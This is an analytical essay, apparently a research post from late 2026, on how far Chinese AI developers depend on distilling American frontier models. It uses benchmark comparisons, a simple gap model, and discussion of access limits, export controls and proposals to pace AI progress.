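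K3 was strong in those areas. On the Artificial Analysis index, it was about a month and a half behind. Its preliminary ECI score of 155.5 fell between those of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Much of the difference probably comes from mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, K3 still trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

The analysis used Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, as its target. Anthropic had published only a score on its own version of the index for that model, which converted to an ECI of about 161. The trend for all Chinese models would reach 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview appeared. Moonshot's own trend would get there after 8.6 months, on December 23, 2026, and Zhipu's a week later. These intervals all start from Mythos Preview's announcement, more than three months before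 K3 came out.

The same analysis found K3 about five months behind when looking back, but estimated 8 to 11 months to match the leader when looking ahead. The forward-looking figure is larger for two reasons. First, Mythos Preview was a large jump, which did not affect the backward-looking gap because K3 was not close to it. Second, Anthropic's models were gaining 25 points a year, or 18 without Mythos Preview, while Zhipu's were gaining 16 and Moonshot's 14.

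These rates can't be used as values of $h$, because the Chinese developers were copying at the time. A follower that gains 14 points a year might gain all 14 by its own work, or 8 by its own work and 6 by copying.

The analysis also found that Chinese scores on the Artificial Analysis index had risen faster than American ones since the autumn of 2025. If that continued, Chinese models would take the lead on that index in late 2027. On the ECI, the trends never crossed. Distillation could explain the fast rise, but so could training aimed at the skills the Artificial Analysis index measures, or followers already knowing which directions work. After that index was revised in October, K3.1 Pro was 18 points behind, which suggests that the trend on the old version was a poor guide.

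### Claude Mythos Preview as a partial test

Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners, mainly so that defenders could find security flaws before attackers had a similar model. Ordinary accounts, real or fake, could not query it. If followers depend heavily on a leader's outputs, they should have taken longer to match this model than to match one that anyone could query.

At first, open-weight models fell well short of the leading models' hacking ability. AISI warned in July that GLM-5.2's progress didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the recent jump in that ability. K3, released that month, did worse than the leaders on a test in which models try to turn software flaws into working attacks. According to NIST, the American standards agency to which CAISI belongs, K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target in 41 attempts, while the most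 capable models did so in 20 of 41 on average.

GLM-5.3, which followed in August, was much better. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that models with abilities like Mythos Preview's "have now arrived", and named GLM-5.3 as one that could build complete attacks by itself. Epoch AI reports in *Open-weight models* that it had GLM-5.3 build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. But doing the same kind of work doesn't make GLM-5.3 equal to Mythos Preview. Barry's estimate of 6 to 7 months, counted back from GLM-5.3's release, points to early 2026, before Mythos Preview. Counted back from October, when the estimate appeared, it points to the spring, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

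The evidence for K3.1 Pro is clearer. AISI found it comparable to Claude Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed the hardest one. Epoch AI reported that Mythos 5 was modestly better than Mythos Preview on cybersecurity benchmarks, so K3.1 Pro had probably matched Mythos Preview in cybersecurity too.

K3.1 Pro had probably come close to Mythos Preview in general ability as well. It scored higher on Raschka's index than any public model before Fable 5.1, including Fable 5, whose ECI score of 160 was about the same as the estimate for Mythos Preview. This comparison combines two different indexes, and the revised Artificial Analysis tests are a reason for caution about K3.1 Pro's scores on older tests.

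K3.1 Pro appeared on October 24, about six and a half months after Mythos Preview. That is earlier than the July forecast for Moonshot, whose 90 percent range began on November 7, although the forecast was for an ECI score. The gap is longer than the four-month average for open-weight models, but within AISI's range for cybersecurity. If Anthropic's restrictions delayed followers, the delay seems to have been no more than two or three months. It may have been shorter, since Moonshot released no new flagship between July and October and could have reached this level earlier without outsiders noticing. But Anthropic's staff had been using a version of Mythos Preview since February 24, so Moonshot was eight months behind what Anthropic had internally.

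### What else could explain the result

Followers never went long without a strong teacher. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step network attack in two of ten runs, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). That difference could easily be chance. Moonshot couldn't query Mythos Preview, but it could try to get almost equally good answers from GPT-5.5.

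Fable 5 followed in June. According to the July analysis, it was probably a smaller model that Anthropic had distilled from Mythos Preview. Fable 5 came too late to help K3 much, but it had been publicly available for nearly four months when K3.1 Pro came out, so Moonshot had plenty of time to train K3.1 Pro on Fable 5's outputs.

Cybersecurity is a better test than general ability because closed models refuse many of the relevant requests. AISI switched off the safeguards behind these refusals when it tested the American models, so it measured skills that ordinary customers could hardly access. The Decoder argued that this explained K3's weakness in cybersecurity.

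Three months later, K3.1 Pro had largely overcome that weakness. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot gave K3's base model substantially more reinforcement learning than before, across hundreds of kinds of task. Moonshot also deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks before releasing the weights, so it may have been capable of more than AISI saw. This is the best evidence so far for Toulme's view, because a follower made fast progress in a field where the leaders' outputs were hard to get.

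It is also a favourable case for reinforcement learning. An attack either works or it doesn't, so software can grade it, and developers can train a model on as many vulnerable programs as they can set up. Success on simulated networks depends heavily on planning and recovering from errors, skills that K3.1 Pro could have learned from Fable's answers to ordinary coding requests. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a follower would do at research or other open-ended work.

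Differences in size and computing power also make the test harder to interpret, but they put the follower at a disadvantage. Mythos is rumoured to have about 10 trillion parameters, while K3 has 2.8 trillion, and Moonshot has far less computing power than Anthropic. If K3.1 Pro had failed to match Mythos Preview, nobody could have told whether it lacked a teacher or was too small. Since it seems to have succeeded, sheer size was apparently not essential for reaching that level, at least on the available tests.

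### How the next year could separate the views

The leaders may now be improving faster than the 18 points a year in the simple model. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score rose by 14 points a year from September 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) then reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 had reached 174 in November 2026, above the earlier trend. GPT-5.5 Pro had scored 159 in April, which implies a pace of about 27 points a year since then. Epoch AI recalculates all the scores as it adds benchmarks, so comparisons between months are approximate, but the increase is too large for recalculation alone to explain.

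The gap in points can grow by almost the same amount whether the leader speeds up or the follower can no longer copy it. The dependent follower from the earlier example starts 6 points behind a leader that gains 18 points a year. If the leader speeds up to 27 points a year and copying continues, the gap is 11.7 points after a year. If the leader stays at 18 and copying stops, the gap is 12 points. The two cases are easier to tell apart when the gap is measured in time, because 11.7 points is 5 months' progress for the faster leader and 12 points is 8 months' progress for the slower one.

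In the autumn of 2026, K3.1 Pro's distance from the leader grew sharply in points, but its lag in months was not longer than usual, either on Raschka's index or in AISI's tests. This is more consistent with the leader and followers both speeding up than with followers having lost something they needed.

But those followers had hardly had time to lose anything. Anthropic disclosed further distillation campaigns in September and introduced new technical measures against them, and Chinese developers released little of note for about two months after K3. Some observers took this lull as proof that Chinese progress had depended on copying. 佘 (2026) called K3.1 Pro a direct counterexample in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a commentary from the week the model appeared, because Moonshot had improved despite the new defences.

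It is too early to rely on either reading. In the simple model, a complete loss of access sets the dependent follower back half a point a month, so after two months it has lost one point, or 20 days of the leader's progress. The 90 percent range for K3's preliminary ECI score was more than four points wide, so a loss at that rate would go undetected for most of a year. Moonshot could also keep training on any answers it had saved before September. 佘 reports Moonshot's explanation that K3's gains came from its new architecture, but this can't account for the improvement from K3 to K3.1 Pro, because the two share a base model.

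By late 2027 the views' predictions should differ. If followers are independent in the strong sense, they will still be about as many months behind as they are now, even if the leaders have blocked nearly all distillation. If they are as dependent as the third follower in the table, they will be about 4 months further behind, and they should lose the most ground on tasks that software can't grade. 祁 expects the gap to widen for several reasons, including tighter limits on chips, less distillation, and the leaders' growing use of their own models to do AI research. If these all happen together, a wider gap won't show which one caused it.

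Comparing the Chinese developers with each other would help distinguish these explanations. ByteDance already forbids its researchers to distill rivals' models, so tighter access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models should affect it little, but could hurt Moonshot and Zhipu much more. If distillation kept those two close to the frontier, they should slip back towards ByteDance. If a chip shortage or a faster leader is widening the gap, ByteDance should fall behind the American developers along with them. Someone would have to test ByteDance's language models regularly to find out.

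## What the answer means for the race

Governments and companies are already deciding who may query American models, who may buy American chips, and whether the leading developers can safely slow down, so they can't wait until late 2027 to learn how much followers depend on copying. CNAS argues that the existing evidence is enough to treat distillation as a significant strategic threat. But a measure that works well when followers rely on distillation may do little against followers that can advance without it.

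### Limits on access

On April 23, 2026, the White House issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, accusing foreign entities based mainly in China of running industrial-scale campaigns to extract the abilities of American frontier models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. The administration promises to share information about these campaigns with American AI companies, help them coordinate, and develop best practices with them. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that the administration also promises to "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. The memorandum itself imposes no penalties.

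In September, three American security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of industrial-scale distillation, according to The Next Web. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that analysts attributed Chinese progress partly to the companies' efficiency, not only to distillation. The advisory is a warning and doesn't prohibit business with the companies it names.

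The proposed Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would allow penalties against foreign entities that have extracted abilities from American frontier models. It would give the executive branch 180 days to identify these entities and require a public list of them. Officials would then vote on whether to add each one to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to it. The president could also choose whether to block a listed company's property and transactions. Just Security considers this discretion useful because the president could bargain by offering to withhold a penalty.

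The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on April 22, and supporters may try to attach it to the annual defence authorization bill. Congress had not yet settled on a final text of that larger bill in mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the full House's version with the Senate Armed Services Committee's. A week later, *bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported on a separate proposal that would have NIST develop guidance on countering foreign distillation.

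The government assessment under the Model Theft Act would cover the role distillation plays in each developer's work, which could help show whether followers still depend on frontier models. Just Security points out that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any particular company, and that the debate so far rests on disclosures by the companies whose models were copied. Officials could add classified intelligence, though the public might see only their conclusions.

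According to 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, critics of the bill think its definition of distillation relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies and change often. They would limit the definition to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. They also want the government to publish a summary of the evidence for each accusation, and to protect open-source development and safety research. Distillation itself is an ordinary technique. Zyphra, an AI developer whose engineer wrote *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, also prefers distilling from models to collecting data from people.

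How much these measures could achieve depends on whether the follower relies on the leaders' models. In the gap model, a complete loss of access puts a dependent follower about 4 months further behind after a year and does not set back an independent one. In both cases, the leaders have to check their customers more closely and turn some away. Just Security expects American cloud providers to face a considerable screening burden if the government lists Chinese developers.

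The companies' own measures also differ in what they prevent. Hiding reasoning traces makes a model harder to imitate, although the TraceForge experiments suggest that a follower can write replacement traces itself. Hiding traces also doesn't stop a follower from using the model as a grader. Restricting a release prevents every use, but only until another company sells a model that is nearly as good. For Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI was selling such a model after 16 days.

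Leaders would therefore gain more from restricting access together. They hesitate to share even information about suspicious accounts, because they don't know what antitrust law allows competitors to tell one another. The Law Reform Institute, one of whose staff wrote the Just Security article, has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for a joint statement that narrow cooperation of this kind is lawful. The agencies issued a similar statement about cybersecurity in 2014. A new statement would be worthwhile even if followers turned out not to depend on frontier models, since it would take little effort and help companies detect fraud.

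### Open-weight models as replacement teachers

A follower that loses access to closed models can still learn from open-weight ones. CNAS warns that once one Chinese developer has copied an ability and released a model that has it, the others can freely distill from that model. Just Security calls this a "distillation cascade" and says controls on named companies can't easily reach it.

The gap model shows why blocking one company may not be enough. Suppose American measures stop the dependent follower, which gains 12 points a year by its own work, from querying closed models, but miss a weaker rival. The rival gains 10 points a year on its own, copies at the same rate as the follower did, and settles 8 points behind the leader. If the rival publishes its weights, the blocked company can copy from the rival's model whenever that model is ahead, and eventually settles 6 points behind the rival,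 or 14 points behind the leader. Without the rival's model, the blocked company would fall 6 points further behind the leader every year.

If the measures stop both companies, the stronger one has no better Chinese model to learn from, but the weaker one can still copy the stronger one and stay 2 points behind it. So a complete block hurts the best follower directly and hurts the others mostly by slowing the best one down.

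An open-weight model also has some advantages as a teacher. Followers can use its full reasoning traces and token probabilities, which developers of closed models usually withhold, and its developer can't withdraw the model after releasing it. Its weakness is that it rarely solves the hardest tasks. For familiar programming and mathematics, a follower may lose very little by switching to an open-weight teacher.

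Washington can't easily remove these models from circulation, and American companies use them. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on a Chinese model, for example. Just Security notes that full sanctions on a Chinese developer would raise hard legal questions for American companies that have built products on its freely licensed weights.

### What export controls can do

The less a follower gains from copying, the more its progress depends on its own chips. Export controls therefore matter more if Toulme is right. To see by how much, suppose new controls halve a follower's compute, and its own progress varies with compute as in Tadepalli's formula, which raises compute to the power 0.45. Its own yearly gain then falls to 73 percent of what it was:

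| Follower | Own gain per year, before and after | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 18 → 13.2 points | grows by 4.8 points a year |
| Dependent, still copying | 12 → 8.8 points | rises from 6 to 9.2 points, then stops |
| Dependent, no longer copying | 12 → 8.8 points | grows by 9.2 points a year instead of 6 |

Copying limits the damage from a chip shortage, because the follower copies more as it falls further behind. Without copying, the damage builds up every year. If the aim is to widen the gap, this favors combining chip controls with limits on access to frontier models. It also means chip controls would keep working against a follower that no longer needed a teacher model.

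In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged the American government not to let China buy powerful AI chips or the machines that make them, and to act against smuggling and against Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. China's government objected strongly, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

The main argument against relying on chip controls is that followers compensate by becoming more efficient. Epoch AI gives the example of DeepSeek, which stayed close behind OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. Efficiency gains are large across the industry. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls sixfold a year. At that rate, halving a follower's compute would delay it in reaching that level by only 4.6 months. The delay would be longer if the leaders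 kept their best methods secret.

Chip controls can't permanently keep a particular ability, such as finding software flaws, out of a follower's hands, because the compute needed for it falls every year. These efficiency gains do less to undermine controls meant to preserve a lead, because the leaders benefit from them too and can use the compute they save for something harder. To catch up through efficiency, followers would need improvements that the leaders lacked, and would have to keep them secret for a while.

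The size of the compute gap is also uncertain. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China, but that a leading American developer has only 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Epoch AI's tenfold figure compares Anthropic with two of China's smaller independent companies, which may explain much of the difference between the two company-level estimates. Parrack estimates that a 3.5-fold advantage makes research about 1.9 times as fast, and Tadepalli's formula gives a similar 1.8.

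By late November, some observers thought the combined pressure was working. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls, the state of the chip systems available to Chinese developers and the crackdown on distillation.

### Models that speed up research

Teortaxes, a pseudonymous commentator, agrees with Toulme that distillation may have stopped mattering, but still expects the gap between leaders and followers to grow because the leaders have larger chip clusters, more data, and models that speed up their research. On this view, a follower can be fully able to improve by itself and still keep falling further behind.

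Tadepalli's formula shows how AI could make the compute gap matter more. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute can progress at 35 percent of the leader's pace if it hires as many researchers. If AI did all the research, labour would depend on compute too, because each copy of a model needs chips to run on. The follower would then have a tenth of the leader's labour as well as a tenth of its compute, and its pace would fall to 10 percent of the leader's. With Parrack's smaller compute gap, the follower's pace would fall from 57 to 29 percent.

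That is an extreme case. People still do part of the work, and Parrack notes that research doesn't divide neatly among many workers. But the calculation also assumes that both companies' models are equally good researchers, and if the leader's are better, the follower does even worse.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. People in the field call this recursive self-improvement. In a conversation published ten days later, *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026), Nathan Lambert asked Jean-Stanislas Denain, who leads Epoch AI's insights team, what the leading companies might be seeing. Denain did not find the companies' published figures strong evidence of an imminent, self-sustaining acceleration.

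Denain was most struck by a figure from OpenAI, whose researchers' spending on Codex, the company's coding agent, was doubling every month. That suggests they found it valuable, but some may have moved to Codex from ChatGPT, which the figure didn't count. Spending also doesn't show how much faster the research goes. Denain saw no sign that insiders had particular alarming evidence that outsiders lacked, though he couldn't rule it out. He still thought the public evidence was enough to take the possibility seriously.

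OpenAI's base models and the best scores on Epoch AI's index have recently been improving faster, which fits Amodei's account. But followers seem to have sped up too, so the gap that Teortaxes expects to widen has grown in index points but not yet in months.

Followers are also trying to use AI in their research. According to CNAS, MiniMax says M2.7 was its first model to assist in its own training. Thibodeau reports that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". A follower's engineers can also use public American models for ordinary programming and analysis, which speeds up their work even if none of the output is used for training. Limits on access to these models would remove this help along with the training data.

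However, the models that matter most for research may never go on sale. If a leader kept its best research model to itself, followers could not query it, so stealing it would become the quickest way to catch up. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, argues that the theft of an automated researcher could erase the American lead, and notes that a security start-up broke into OpenAI in July. A thief would still need chips to run the stolen model, and a company with a tenth of the leader's compute could run only about a tenth as many copies.

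### The debate on slowing down

In the summer of 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means deliberately controlling how fast AI improves. In a September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

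Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for safety work before models reach critical levels of ability. In the follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also wants the United States to keep its export controls while it talks to China.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that no one knows what "pacing" means or how anyone would enforce it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their compute, have an auditor verify this, and move much of it from making models more capable to serving customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a runaway acceleration driven by AI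 doing AI research) by a year.

Whether the United States could slow down alone depends largely on what followers would do in the meantime. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, posted on LessWrong on December 1, 2026, tilmanr and Joachim Schaeffer argue for asking what the gap would be if American developers slowed down, which the current lag doesn't show. They divide Chinese ability into a homegrown part, which comes from China's own compute, talent and data, and an American-derived part, which comes from distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage, returning employees and the use of American models. They single out distillation because it may matter a great deal and is comparatively easy to fix.

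If most Chinese AI progress comes from the United States, slowing American progress would slow Chinese progress too. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason to start with domestic regulation, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. mtslive points out a tension between two claims that opponents of a slowdown sometimes make together, that China would overtake a slower United States and that Chinese developers advance by copying it.

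### How long a lead would last

The gap model can put rough numbers on this. In a complete pause, the leader's yearly gain $g$ is zero, and the gap changes at the rate

$$\frac{\mathrm{d}G}{\mathrm{d}t} = -h - d\,G$$

where $h$ is the follower's own yearly gain and $d$ its copying rate. If the gap is $G_0$ when the pause begins, the follower draws level after

$$T = \frac{1}{d}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{d\,G_0}{h}\right)$$

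years, or simply $G_0/h$ years if it can't copy. The dependent follower starts 6 points behind and gains 12 points a year by its own work. Without copying, it needs half a year. With copying, it needs about 5 months, because it can still learn from the models the leader released before pausing. That help shrinks as the follower catches up and has less left to learn.

The next table does the same for the other followers in the model and adds a case in which the leader slows to half speed, or 9 points a year. Each figure is the number of months until the follower catches up with the leader.

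| Follower | Pause, copying continues | Pause, copying stops | Half speed, copying continues | Half speed, copying stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Slightly dependent | 4 | 5 | 10 | 12 |
| Dependent | 5 | 6 | 13 | 24 |
| Heavily dependent | 7 | 12 | never | never |

In a full pause, the outcome depends mostly on how fast the follower progresses by itself. Ending distillation gains the leader one extra month against the dependent follower and more than five against the heavily dependent one, which can do little by itself. A follower with no progress of its own would never quite catch up, and mtslive's argument is strongest in this case. If Toulme is right that followers can improve by themselves, a pause would erase the leader's advantage in about as long as the gap people now quote.

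If the leader slows to half speed, dependence matters much more, because a small difference in yearly gains then determines how quickly the gap closes. The independent follower catches up in 8 months, while the dependent one needs 13 months if it can copy and two years if it can't. The heavily dependent follower never catches up. It settles 1.5 points behind if it can copy and falls further behind if it can't.

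Slowing down can also delay the leader's progress for longer than pausing. Assuming that copying has stopped, a full pause delays progress by 6 months before the dependent follower catches up. At half speed, the leader makes one year's normal progress in the two years before the follower catches up, a delay of 12 months. That only just reaches the lower end of Amodei's year or two. If the follower were independent, the leader could delay by only 4 months at either speed, and a longer delay would require China's agreement or a willingness to lose the lead.

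A short pause carries little risk by any of these estimates. Abu Baker (2026) argues in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* that the United States could slow down for a month without losing its lead. In the model, no follower closes more than 1.5 of the 6 points in a month.

### How far the estimates rest on assumptions

The 6-point gap and the followers' yearly gains are invented, and the results change in proportion to some of these numbers. If the gap were twice as large, a follower without copying would need twice as long to close it. A 12-point gap may be closer to the current one. A reply to Abu Baker puts K3.1 Pro at 162 on Epoch AI's index, 12 points below Claude Fable 5.2's 174. At the 14 points a year that Moonshot was gaining before K3, it would need about 10 months to reach 174. K3's preliminary score was 155.5 in July, so at the pace from K3 to K3.1 Pro, Moonshot would need about 6 months.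 The second estimate is less reliable because it uses only two scores, and both rates include whatever Moonshot learned by copying.

These calculations also start from the leaders' public models. If the leaders paused only after building a much stronger internal model, followers would have more catching up to do and couldn't query that model.

A follower's pace might not stay constant during a pause either. Once it got close to the leader, it would probably slow down, because it would have to find out for itself which research directions were worth pursuing. But if the Chinese government saw a chance to take the lead, it might pool its companies' chips or spend more, which would speed the follower up. The model also leaves out AI-assisted research. If the leader stopped using its AI to build better AI while its followers kept using theirs, it would give up the advantage that Teortaxes expects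 to widen the gap.

Parrack thinks the United States can slow down because its real advantage is compute, rather than a research lead of a few months. If China put half its compute into research, American developers could each match that amount with a small fraction of their own. Suppose the United States had nine units of compute and China had one. If an American developer spent half a unit on research, the United States would have 8.5 units left for running AI in the economy and the military, 17 times China's 0.5. The argument depends on export controls holding and on American developers protecting their models and methods from theft. It is weaker if the slowdown leads Washington to relax the controls.

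This is a reason not to assume that a follower wins when it draws level. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't stop while China continues, but says Amodei mostly asserts, rather than shows, that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Bauschard asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model would become military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would count for so little. A small Chinese lead in model quality would matter less if the United States could run nine times as much AI as China, and much more if a slightly better model could rapidly improve itself.

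An agreement with China would change the calculation because the follower would slow down too. Thibodeau reports that on November 20, the day after meeting Xi Jinping, President Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's record of the meeting adds little detail. If both sides halved their pace and copying continued, the dependent follower would settle 3 points behind instead of 6. At its reduced speed, the leader would take 4 months to cover those 3 points, the same time lag as before the slowdown.
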